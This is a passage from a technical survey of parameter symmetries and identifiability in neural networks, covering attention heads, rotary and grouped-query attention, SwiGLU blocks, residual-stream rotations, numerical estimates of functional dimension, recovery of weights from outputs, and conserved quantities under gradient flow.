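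The main proof instead compares dimensions. Grillo and Montúfar calculate that blending the two neurons reduces the dimension of the set of functions by two, whereas removing a neuron from the architecture reduces it by at least three, so a narrower network cannot compute most functions in their open set. This calculation omits the changes that move the two neurons' biases into the output biases. With those included, the family of hidden symmetries has four dimensions. This agrees with the general formula of Gegenfurtner and colleagues, which gives r² dimensions for r always-on neurons if r exceeds neither the width of the previous layer nor the number of outputs. The comparison still works if the widths of the layers on either side of every hidden layer add up to at least five, because removing a neuron reduces the dimension by that sum. In the narrowest architectures the two reductions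 are equal, so the conclusion depends on the argument about rank.

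## Proofs for transformers

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feedforward blocks. In an attention layer, weight matrices multiply each other in pairs with no activation function in between. As in a linear network, multiplying one matrix in a pair by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged. For a single attention layer with typical weights, these changes and reorderings of the attention heads account for the entire equivalence class. Researchers know of further symmetries in whole transformers but have not proved that the list is complete.

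### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers. An attention head lets each token collect information from the others. It has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. With tokens written as rows, the score between tokens x and y is the dot product of the query xQ and the key yK:

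(xQ)·(yK) = x QKᵀ yᵀ

(Most models also divide by a constant, which does not affect the argument.) Softmax turns the scores between x and all the tokens y₁, y₂, … into positive weights p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. The head's output at x is

(p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + …) VO

An attention layer adds up the outputs of several heads. A head's width is the number of columns of its Q, usually d divided by the number of heads.

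The four matrices affect the output only through the products QKᵀ and VO. One can therefore insert any invertible matrix M and cancel it. Replacing Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ gives

QM(K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

Replacing V by VN and O by N⁻¹O preserves VO in the same way. For example, let d and the head's width both be 2, and let M have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1):

| Matrix | Rows before | Rows after |
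|---|---|---|
| Q | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (4, 3), (7, 4) |
| K | (1, 0), (2, 1) | (1, −1), (1, 0) |
| QKᵀ | (1, 4), (3, 7) | (1, 4), (3, 7) |

The change alters every entry of the query matrix but leaves all attention scores the same. For example, the token (0, 1) has the query (3, 1) before the change and (7, 4) after it. The token (1, 0) has the key (1, 0) before and (1, −1) after. The score between them is 3 both times. Rescaling a ReLU neuron preserves the signs of its weights, whereas a suitable M can turn any nonzero row of Q into any other nonzero row.

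Some attention layers add biases to the queries and keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that some bias terms have no effect. A key bias b adds the same amount, (xQ)·b, to every score of the token x, so it does not change the softmax weights. A query bias does affect the weights, because it adds different amounts for different keys.

### The only symmetries of one attention layer

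Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that these changes and reordering the heads are the only symmetries of a multi-head attention layer, under three conditions:

1. No head is wider than the token vectors.
2. In every head, QKᵀ and VO have the highest rank that the head's width allows.
3. No two heads have the same product QKᵀ.

If two layers meet these conditions and give the same outputs for all sequences of every length, one can reorder the heads of the first and choose an M and an N for each head to obtain the second.

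The proof rests on linear independence, as Sussmann's theorem for tanh neurons does. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, give a short version that uses sequences of three tokens, a + tu, a and a, where t is a number that varies. At the last token, the score for the first token exceeds the other two scores by st, where s = a QKᵀ uᵀ. The first token's attention weight is therefore

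eˢᵗ/(eˢᵗ + 2) = sigmoid(st − ln 2)

As a function of t, this is a sigmoid neuron with incoming weight s. Heads with different products QKᵀ have different values of s for almost every choice of a and u. Sigmoid neurons with different incoming weights are linearly independent, so the outputs of these heads cannot cancel. As with tanh neurons, every head therefore has a partner in the other layer with the same QKᵀ and the same VO. By a standard result in linear algebra, two factorizations of a matrix into full-rank factors differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives M and N.

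If both layers have the same number of heads, only one of them needs to meet the conditions. That layer's heads all have different products, so the other layer must have a separate head to match each one, and no heads are left over.

If two heads have the same QKᵀ, they assign the same attention weights, so only the sum of their products VO affects the output. Kim and Kim merge such heads into one. The rank condition rules out a different problem. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the function abx. If ab = 6, multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number can produce every other pair with that product. The pairs (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but no such rescaling turns one into the other.

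Weights that violate the conditions are solutions to polynomial equations, so random weights almost surely meet the conditions. When the conditions hold, a layer with H heads of width d/H has 2d²/H redundant directions among its 4d² weights, one for each entry of each head's M and N. As Morrow points out, the redundant share is 1/(2H), or half for one head and 1/64 for 32 heads.

### Rotary position encoding

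The scores described so far do not depend on token order, so transformers need another source of information about position. The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged. Adding fixed vectors only shifts the inputs, and the layer can still receive any sequence.

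Many newer language models use rotary position encoding instead. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. The points rotate by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed in each plane. The score between a token x at position m and a token y at position n is then

x Q R(m − n) Kᵀ yᵀ

where R(m − n) rotates each plane by the difference between the two angles. After the change by M, the middle of this expression is M R(m − n) M⁻¹. It equals R(m − n) only if M commutes with the rotation, meaning that the order of the two does not matter.

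The M in the numerical example does not commute with rotations. Suppose the positions of the two tokens require rotating the query a quarter turn clockwise. The original query (3, 1) becomes (1, −3), and its score with the key (1, 0) is 1. The changed query (7, 4) becomes (4, −7), and its score with the changed key (1, −1) is 11.

In a single plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with such a rotation are those that rotate all vectors by the same angle and scale them by the same factor. Applying such a matrix is the same as multiplying by a nonzero complex number. For example, turning the query and the key 45 degrees clockwise, then multiplying the query's length by √2 and dividing the key's length by √2, gives (4, −2) and (½, −½). Their score is 3 without the quarter turn and 1 with it, as before.

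M cannot mix two planes, because they rotate at different speeds. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that if several planes rotated at the same speed, any invertible complex matrix could mix them.

Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains between the queries and keys. They assume that Q, K, V and O have full rank in every head, that none of the matrices producing the scores is zero, and that no two heads assign scores in the same way at every relative position. Then the only symmetries are reordering the heads, multiplying each plane by a nonzero complex number between Q and K, and inserting any invertible matrix between V and O. For a head of width 128, rotary encoding reduces the query-key freedom from 16,384 dimensions to 128. The value-output freedom remains at 16,384 because rotary encoding does not act on the values.

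Tran, Bui and colleagues conclude that rotary attention can represent a larger class of functions than ordinary attention. The theorem implies that the class has a higher dimension, because the same number of weights has fewer redundant directions. It does not imply that rotary attention can compute everything that ordinary attention can. Rotary encoding also gives the key bias an effect if the layer adds the bias before the rotation, because the bias's contribution to an attention score then depends on the key's position.

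### Grouped-query attention

Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. If we change a shared key matrix, we have to undo the same change in every query matrix in the group. Each group therefore has one M and one N, however many query heads it contains.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for full-rank matrices and distinct products QKᵀ, these changes produce all nearby settings with the same function. The proof uses the theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues, which would allow a separate M for each query head. But in a grouped layer, separate choices would turn the one shared key matrix into several. The result does not classify distant settings, such as those that reorder the groups or the query heads within a group.

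The same reasoning works with rotary encoding, and Morrow combines the two reductions. The table gives the numbers for tokens with 4,096 coordinates and 32 query heads of width 128, with no biases:

| Attention layer | Between Q and K | Between V and O | Redundant directions | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any invertible matrix per head | Any invertible matrix per head | 1,048,576 | 1.56% |
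| Rotary | A complex number per plane and head | Any invertible matrix per head | 528,384 | 0.79% |
| Grouped, 8 groups | Any invertible matrix per group | Any invertible matrix per group | 262,144 | 0.63% |
| Rotary and grouped | A complex number per plane and group | Any invertible matrix per group | 132,096 | 0.31% |

### Feedforward blocks

A feedforward block passes each token separately through one hidden layer. If its activation function is GELU, permutation is its only standard symmetry, as in any other GELU network.

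Llama-style language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU instead. Each hidden neuron has two vectors of incoming weights, g for the gate and u for the ungated branch, and a vector w of outgoing weights. It contributes

SiLU(x·g) (x·u) w

to the output. Permutation still works if g, u and w move together. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also derives a rescaling: for any nonzero c, multiplying u by c and dividing w by c preserves every neuron's contribution. For instance, if x·g = 1, x·u = 3 and the outgoing weight is 2, the contribution is 0.731 × 3 × 2 ≈ 4.39. With c = −10, it is 0.731 × (−30) × (−0.2), which is the same. The number c can be negative, unlike in ReLU rescaling, because the ungated branch does not pass through an activation function.

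Rescaling the gate changes the function because, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, SiLU lacks the positive homogeneity of ReLU. For example, doubling the gate's input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.731 to 1.762, which is more than double. With a ReLU gate, one could also rescale g by any positive number and compensate in w.

These changes are not the only ones at every setting. Since SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, two neurons with opposite gates can compute a plain product. Writing a for x·g and b for x·u,

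SiLU(a)b − SiLU(−a)b = ab = SiLU(b)a − SiLU(−b)a

One can therefore swap the weights of the gate with those of the ungated branch. Permutation and rescaling cannot produce this swap, and no single neuron of this kind can compute the product ab, so the swap is a hidden symmetry of an irreducible pair.

### Rotating the residual stream

Between its layers, a transformer keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each attention layer or feedforward block takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In many models, RMSNorm first divides this input by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared coordinates.

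An orthogonal matrix G, which represents a rotation or reflection, preserves the length of every vector and hence its root mean square. It follows that

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G

For example, some rotation takes (3, 4) to (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so RMSNorm divides both by the same number, about 3.54.

Now multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by G on the right. The stream changes from x to xG. To compensate, multiply every matrix W that reads from the stream by Gᵀ on the left. Each block then receives the same input as before, because

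RMSNorm(xG)GᵀW = RMSNorm(x)GGᵀW = RMSNorm(x)W

*QuaRot* (2024) gives this argument and credits the theorem to Ashkboos and colleagues, who published it in 2024 with SliceGPT, a method for compressing language models. The argument has the same structure as the proofs for single neurons, with RMSNorm in place of the activation function. Godfrey and colleagues' theorem that no such change can mix two neurons does not apply, because RMSNorm acts on the whole vector rather than on each coordinate separately.

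As *ARO* (2026) stresses, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, all the layers, and the final output matrix must share a single G because they all use the same stream. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the choice of G adds 8,386,560 redundant directions.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and a rotation does not commute with this step. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) solve this by moving the learned numbers into the next weight matrix, which leaves the function unchanged. They also show that multiplying everything written to the stream by the same positive number does not change the function, because RMSNorm divides that number out. This is only approximate if the model adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Li and Shen use these symmetries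 to align separately trained transformers.

LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before rescaling it. This treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, so only rotations and reflections that leave this vector unchanged or flip its sign commute with LayerNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus et al., 2025) recovers the other rotations by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm and moving the subtraction into the neighboring matrices. The rewritten network computes the same function but has a different architecture, so the rewriting does not enlarge the equivalence classes of the original architecture.

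Rotating the stream also changes the products that determine a single attention layer. QKᵀ becomes GᵀQKᵀG, and VO becomes GᵀVOG. Their entries therefore depend on the stream's coordinates, which matters for methods that interpret those entries.

### Deep networks of attention layers

The theorem for one layer compares two layers that receive the same inputs and give the same outputs. For two deep networks that compute the same function, only the first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs have to match. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a network has no continuous symmetries beyond those of its layers if the network's function determines the function of every layer. Rotating the residual stream violates this condition because it changes what each layer computes but not what the network computes.

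Even the published lists of symmetries for one transformer block are incomplete. Tran, Vo and colleagues give one for a block with attention, LayerNorm and a ReLU feedforward network. It includes permutations of the ReLU neurons but omits positive rescaling.

In 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues described the identifiability of deep networks with nonlinear attention as an open problem. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn had proved identifiability for networks with one head per layer and no softmax, and had conjectured a similar result for attention with softmax. Konda's *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* proved the conjecture in October 2026, for softmax and other analytic functions. The theorem covers networks that have one head per layer, let every token attend to every other, and have no residual connections, normalization of the stream or feedforward blocks.

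Without residual connections, the value matrices of all the layers combine into one matrix L. One can also rewrite each layer's QKᵀ in the coordinates of the network's input, which gives a score matrix Sᵢ for layer i. For softmax, Konda proves that the function determines L and every Sᵢ, provided that L is not zero and no Sᵢ satisfies Sᵢᵀ = −Sᵢ. The proof has three steps:

1. Give every token the same vector m. Any weighted average of equal vectors is the same vector, so every token's output is Lm. This determines L.
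2. Use two tokens that differ slightly, m + εz and m − εz. The first layer moves their average by an amount of order ε², which depends on S₁. It also shrinks the difference between them from order ε to order ε³.
3. The second layer therefore moves the average only by an amount of order ε⁶, and the third by one of order ε¹⁸. The lowest order determines S₁. After subtracting the exact effect of the first layer, one can read S₂ from the lowest order that remains, and so on.

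With ε = 0.1, the three effects are about 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. A score matrix in a deep layer can therefore be unique in theory and still have almost no measurable effect on these inputs.

The excluded settings form a negligible set, but some have much larger equivalence classes. If a layer's score matrix is zero, every token receives the unweighted average of all the tokens. The later layers then average identical vectors, so their score matrices don't affect the output.

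Konda leaves multiple heads, masks that hide later tokens, and residual connections to future work. Residual connections create new cases in which different weights compute the same function, since a block that always outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream and can swap places with its neighbor. Tran, Bui and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

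## Numerical measurements of redundancy and recovery of weights from outputs

For deep ReLU networks, the proofs show that identifiable parameter settings exist but mostly do not show how common they are. Researchers can estimate the functional dimension numerically at any particular setting, and a value below the maximum suggests hidden symmetries. Recovery experiments test uniqueness more directly by trying to reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs.

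### Estimating functional dimension

To estimate the functional dimension, one calculates the matrix of output derivatives on a large sample of inputs and finds its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. For the small ReLU network 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2), five inputs give these rows:

| Input | Neurons on | w₁ | b₁ | v₁ | w₂ | b₂ | v₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | 4 | 2 | 5 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
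| 1 | Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 5. No further input can raise it, because the network has seven parameters and two rescaling directions.

The rank depends on where the inputs lie. Above x = 1/3, both neurons are on and the derivatives change linearly with x, so the row from a third input there is a combination of the first two. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives the general rule that, for most parameter settings of a network with n inputs, n + 1 well-placed points in a linear region contribute as much to the rank as that region can. On a dataset with no inputs below 1/3, the small network's rank would be 2 however large the dataset, with one direction for the slope of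 5x − 4 and one for its intercept.

An estimate from a finite sample can therefore be too low but not too high. If no input is below −2, the estimated rank for the small network is at most 4. This happens about 79% of the time with ten inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and about once in 100,000 tries with 500.

### Randomly initialized networks

Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of random ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers and one output. The number of inputs and the width of every hidden layer were both 5, both 10 or both 15. For each architecture they drew 5,000 settings, using the standard initial distribution of weights for ReLU networks and small random biases. The number of normally distributed inputs was 100 times the highest possible dimension. That maximum is 80 for the smallest architecture, which means 8,000 inputs. The share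 of networks that reached the maximum was as follows:

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Networks have full dimension less often as depth increases and more often as width and input dimension increase together. Grigsby and colleagues suggest the latter occurs because bent hyperplanes are more likely to cross in a space with more dimensions. When they kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly. They note that a wider network has a higher maximum dimension, which may be harder to reach exactly.

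Dead neurons account for only part of the shortfall. In a network with three hidden layers of width 5, ten neurons receive inputs that are never negative, and each has a 1 in 64 chance of having five negative weights and a negative bias. About 15% of networks would have at least one such neuron, but 75% fell short of the maximum. At width 15, the corresponding figures are 0.05% and 34%.

Where many networks reached the maximum, the lower estimates clustered at values about one width apart. Grigsby and colleagues do not explain the clusters, because they calculate that a dead neuron lowers the dimension by twice the width. That figure applies to neurons that feed another hidden layer, but a neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight. A dead neuron there lowers the dimension by the width plus one, which would fit the observed spacing.

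The rank also doesn't measure equivalent weight settings that are not part of a continuous family. For example, Ramakrishnan's network with three reversible neurons has dimension 10, the full dimension for its architecture.

A low estimate can also mean that the sample missed some folds. In the smallest architecture, the share of networks at full dimension hardly changed as the number of inputs approached 100 times the maximum, but a larger sample from the same distribution may still miss regions far from the origin. Gegenfurtner and colleagues classified sign patterns that make about 99% of parameter settings identifiable for two hidden layers of ten neurons. In this experiment, 48% of networks with three such layers were at full dimension. Either the third layer adds many redundancies or the sampled inputs miss some folds, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

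### Redundancy on a given set of inputs

The rank on a particular dataset measures something different from the rank over all inputs. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) tracked both while training networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The rank on the training images fell during training, while the highest rank over all possible inputs, estimated with random inputs, stayed close to the number of parameters.

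Training thus led to weights at which more small changes leave the outputs on the images unchanged, at least to first order. Most of those changes alter the function on other inputs, so a low rank on the training data is not evidence of a large equivalence class. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that permutation and positive rescaling change neither rank.

A rank calculation can also show whether a given finite set of inputs determines the weights locally. Stock and Gribonval had characterized when some suitable set exists, and Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give conditions that apply to any set one already has. They first remove the freedom to rescale by fixing, for each hidden neuron, the outgoing weight with the largest absolute value. This leaves F free parameters, where F is the number of parameters minus the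 number of hidden neurons. They then compare two ranks:

- R is the rank of the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the free parameters. If R = F, every nearby setting with the same outputs on these inputs is a rescaled copy. This condition is sufficient.
- P is the number of independent linear conditions that the outputs impose on the path products, the products of weights along paths through the network. If R = P and both are less than F, some nearby setting outside the orbit has the same outputs. Recovery therefore requires that R be less than P or equal to F.

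The two conditions don't cover the case where R is less than both P and F. In that case, the derivatives don't capture all the information in the outputs, and the weights may or may not be unique. The function t³ is a simpler example of this behavior, since its value determines t everywhere even though its slope at zero is zero.

The path products of all networks with a given architecture form a curved surface of dimension F, apart from degenerate cases such as neurons with no outgoing weights. The path products that would give the observed outputs form a flat set. The inputs locally determine the weights if and only if the surface and the flat set share no other point near the network's own path products.

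The sufficient condition requires at least F output values. The five inputs in the table meet it for the small network. A network with 784 input neurons, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 output neurons has F = 89,410. Each input gives 10 output values, so the condition requires at least 8,941 inputs. Calculating P for that network would involve a matrix with about 7.85 million columns, one for each path up to the last hidden layer, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently.

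### Rebuilding layers from folds

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) tested whether a program could rebuild a network using only its outputs at chosen inputs. The program searches along long lines in input space for points where the output's slope changes, then fits a hyperplane to the boundary near each point. A boundary that continues straight across the input space belongs to a neuron in the first layer, and its equation gives that neuron's incoming weights and bias, except for their scale and overall sign.

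The program then follows the remaining folds to where they bend at first-layer folds, and calculates the connecting weights and the missing signs from the bends.

Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, and the second layer of networks with two, from their outputs. Some networks had random weights, and others were trained to classify MNIST images or to memorize arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. Every hidden layer other than the one being recovered had ten neurons. The recovered weights agreed very closely with the true ones after Rolnick and Körding matched the order of the neurons and scaled each neuron's incoming weights to length one. The uniqueness theorems leave this order and scale undetermined. The number of outputs needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to that layer's width.

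The program sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights, which happens when the folds of two connected neurons do not cross. No method can recover some of these weights, because if two connected neurons are never on for the same input, a small change to the weight between them does not change the function. The program still recovered the other weights.

The experiments did not try to recover layers beyond the second, so only the proof supports recovery of those layers. The procedure fails if someone adds noise to the outputs, because it detects folds from exact changes in slope.

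### Imitation by wider networks

Smooth activation functions have no folds to locate. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, instead train new networks, called students, to imitate the outputs of a target network. If a student of the same size matched the target's function exactly, uniqueness would imply that it had the target's weights up to the standard symmetries. But such students rarely match the function exactly. For one target with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 students of the same size did.

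Wider students learn the function more easily. Like Farrugia-Roberts's reducible tanh networks, they contain every neuron needed to compute the function, plus spare neurons whose weights differ from one student to the next. Martinelli and colleagues therefore train several students and group neurons with similar incoming weights, comparing only the directions of the weight vectors for ReLU and first flipping neurons to a common sign for tanh. Groups with members from many students correspond to neurons of the target.

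The main test used 150 artificial target networks, with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. Their activation function had neither a sign-flip nor a rescaling symmetry. With student networks four times as wide as the target, the method recovered 118 targets (79%) to within numerical precision. It found the right number of neurons in 111 of these and at most four too many in the other seven. Targets with many neurons per input were the hardest to recover.

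The failures are consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which did not apply because the students had not learned the target's function exactly.

Martinelli and colleagues also recovered networks with one hidden layer that they had trained on images. These are five of the 15 results, where a cosine distance of zero means that the incoming weights have exactly the same direction:

| Training images | Activation | Neurons in target | Recovered width relative to target | Average cosine distance |
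|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softplus plus a steep sigmoid | 256 | 1.008 | 0.00021 |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.00013 |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.00046 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR10 (color photographs) | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0024 |

Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth approximation of ReLU. Martinelli and colleagues report an excess width of less than 10%, which is true of ten of the 15 networks. In the worst case, the reconstruction had 123 neurons instead of 64, even though the weights it matched to the target's neurons pointed in nearly the right directions.

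Softplus satisfies the same reversal identity as ReLU and GELU. With any of the three, a wide student may contain a neuron's reverse instead of the neuron itself, while spare neurons supply the missing linear term. The method therefore recovers these neurons only up to reversal and fits a linear correction afterward. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems for ReLU, because those theorems compare networks of the same width.

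For deeper targets, the method reconstructs one layer at a time. On a network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, trained on MNIST, it found the correct width for the first two layers but four neurons too many for the third. Training wider students to a sufficiently small error takes so much computation that the method has worked only on small networks.

### Similar functions with distant weights

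Approximate recovery is reliable only if small errors in the outputs lead to small errors in the weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, show that this can fail with just two hidden neurons. For any positive whole number k, let

gₖ(x, y) = k ReLU(kx) − k ReLU(kx − y/k²)

If x and y are between −1 and 1, the two terms differ by at most 1/k, so the function approaches zero as k grows. A network can compute the zero function with all its weights at zero. But the first neuron has a gradient jump of k × k = k². Every equivalent weight setting must have the same jump, so the neuron that produces it must have an incoming weight vector of length at least k or an outgoing weight of at least k.

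For k = 100, the output never exceeds 0.01 in size on this square, yet every equivalent network has an incoming length or an outgoing weight of at least 100. The large weights come from a slope of 10,000, which occurs only in a wedge at most a millionth wide, so it would hardly be detectable from outputs at ordinary sample points.

Requiring the slopes to be close as well as the outputs rules out this example, but not all others. A single neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight zero computes the zero function. The function 0.001 ReLU(y) differs from the zero function by at most 0.001 in slope. Any one-neuron network that computes it must have incoming weights in the direction (0, 1), so its first incoming weight is zero instead of one. The two networks' weights therefore stay at least one unit apart, even if 0.001 is replaced by a smaller positive number.

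Berner and colleagues prove that three restrictions restore stability for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Each neuron's largest incoming and outgoing weights must have the same absolute value, no two neurons may have incoming weights in the same direction, and two extra constant inputs must have positive weights, which prevents neurons from pointing in opposite directions. If the slopes of two such networks differ by at most ε everywhere, some weight setting equivalent to the second network's has every weight within 4√ε of the corresponding weight in the first. For ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.04. Because of the square root, the error in the weights can still be far larger than the error in the slopes.

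### Learning symmetries from a network

*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that searches for symmetries automatically by training a second network, which takes the original network's weights and returns changed ones. The training penalizes changes that affect the original network's outputs on chosen inputs, and pairs of successive changes that do not match the corresponding single change. A further penalty keeps the changes from shrinking to nothing.

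They also tried a simpler search, limited to continuous changes whose rate is a linear function of the weights plus a constant. It recovered the known symmetries of five small linear and ReLU networks without their number being given in advance. In a ReLU network with widths 2, 3, 3 and 1, for example, it found exactly six independent directions, one rescaling for each hidden neuron. A change had to be a symmetry at 512 random settings at once, so this search addresses Hecht-Nielsen's weaker question and would miss hidden symmetries that exist only at particular settings.

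Most of the new symmetries that Zhao and colleagues report preserve outputs only on a fixed set of inputs. For instance, the sigmoid network

f(x) = sigmoid(0·x) + sigmoid(0·x)

outputs 1 everywhere. Changing the second neuron's incoming weight from 0 to 1 raises its output at x = 1 from 0.5 to 0.731. Lowering the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.538 cancels the increase, so the output at x = 1 is still 1. At x = −1, however, the new network outputs 0.538. With k fixed inputs, k neurons can generally compensate for any change to another neuron in the same way. A hidden layer with more neurons than there are inputs therefore has continuous families of such changes, whatever its smooth activation function.

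The learned changes behaved like this example. In a network with two sigmoid neurons and one fixed input, they moved the affected weights by about 12%. The error was about 0.004% of the typical output size on the fixed input and 11% on new inputs. In tanh and GELU networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, only two of five training runs for each activation met all the accuracy targets.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They changed one neuron in a feedforward block and adjusted others to compensate, to preserve the model's outputs on a passage of 16 tokens. The affected weights changed by only 0.069%. On that passage, the outputs changed 129 times less than after a random weight change of similar size, though an explicit formula for the compensation preserved them slightly better. On other text, the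 edit's error was about 15 times larger than on the passage.

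## Observations of trained networks: which equivalent weights training reaches

All members of an equivalence class have the same loss, but a training run ends at only one of them. In ReLU networks, the starting weights and weight decay largely determine the scale of each neuron, while the order of the neurons is random. Runs with different random starting weights usually end in different classes. Even so, reordering the neurons of one of two such networks sometimes makes the average of their weights perform about as well as either network.

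### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously at the rate −g, where g is the gradient of the loss.

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. Rescaling turns these into λw, λb and v/λ without changing the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to λ is zero. At λ = 1, this means

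w·g_w + b g_b − v·g_v = 0

where g_w, g_b and g_v are the parts of the gradient that belong to w, b and v. Under gradient flow, w moves at the rate −g_w, so ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·g_w. The same calculation for b and v gives

d/dt (‖w‖² + b² − ‖v‖²) = −2(w·g_w + b g_b − v·g_v) = 0

The squared norm of the incoming weights and bias, minus the squared norm of the outgoing weights, therefore stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) derive this for neurons without biases. They credit Saxe and colleagues with the first version, for linear networks, and Du and colleagues with the proof for deeper ReLU networks.

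We call this difference the neuron's imbalance. In the network 2 ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(x + 2), the first neuron has imbalance 9 + 1 − 4 = 6 and the second has 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. Rescaling the first neuron by λ changes its imbalance to 10λ² − 4/λ², which increases with λ and takes every value exactly once. So if gradient flow ends at this function, the starting imbalance determines the neuron's scale. A neuron that starts with imbalance 6 ends with incoming weight 3, and one that starts with 999.96 ends with incoming weight 30.

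The imbalance can also limit which functions training can reach. With a single output, v² equals ‖w‖² + b² minus the imbalance. If the imbalance is negative, v can never reach zero or change sign. For example, rescaling the first neuron by λ = 0.1 gives 20 ReLU(0.3x − 0.1), whose imbalance is −399.9. Its outgoing weight stays above 19.99 under gradient flow, while the original neuron's can become negative. Two equivalent starting points can therefore lead to different functions, and Nurisso and colleagues show that training may be unable to reach the best function from some of these points. With two or more outputs, the outgoing weights can change direction without passing through zero.

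Actual training takes steps of a finite size h. Each step changes the imbalance by

h²(‖g_w‖² + g_b² − ‖g_v‖²)

so the imbalance drifts slowly when steps are small. Adam, a common optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, does not generally conserve it even with infinitely small steps.

### How weight decay affects scale

Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which does depend on a neuron's scale. If the penalty includes biases, a rescaled neuron contributes

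λ²(‖w‖² + b²) + ‖v‖²/λ²

The product of the two terms does not depend on λ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. For the first neuron of the small network, the sum is 10λ² + 4/λ², which is smallest at λ = 0.4^¼ ≈ 0.795. The balanced neuron is 2.515 ReLU(2.386x − 0.795), and its sum of squares is 12.65, down from 14. At any minimum of the loss plus the penalty, every neuron is balanced in this way, because otherwise rescaling it would lower the penalty without changing the function.

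Training may take a long time to balance the weights. If weight decay pulls every weight and bias toward zero at a rate of α times its size, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2αt) under gradient flow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and α = 0.0001, halving the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) compared trained networks with their balanced copies in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They left biases out of the sum of squares, which would move the example neuron's balance point to about 0.816. In a deeper network, the weight between two hidden neurons is outgoing for one and incoming for the other, so neurons cannot be balanced separately. Laurent and colleagues proved that exactly one combination of scales still minimizes the sum of squares.

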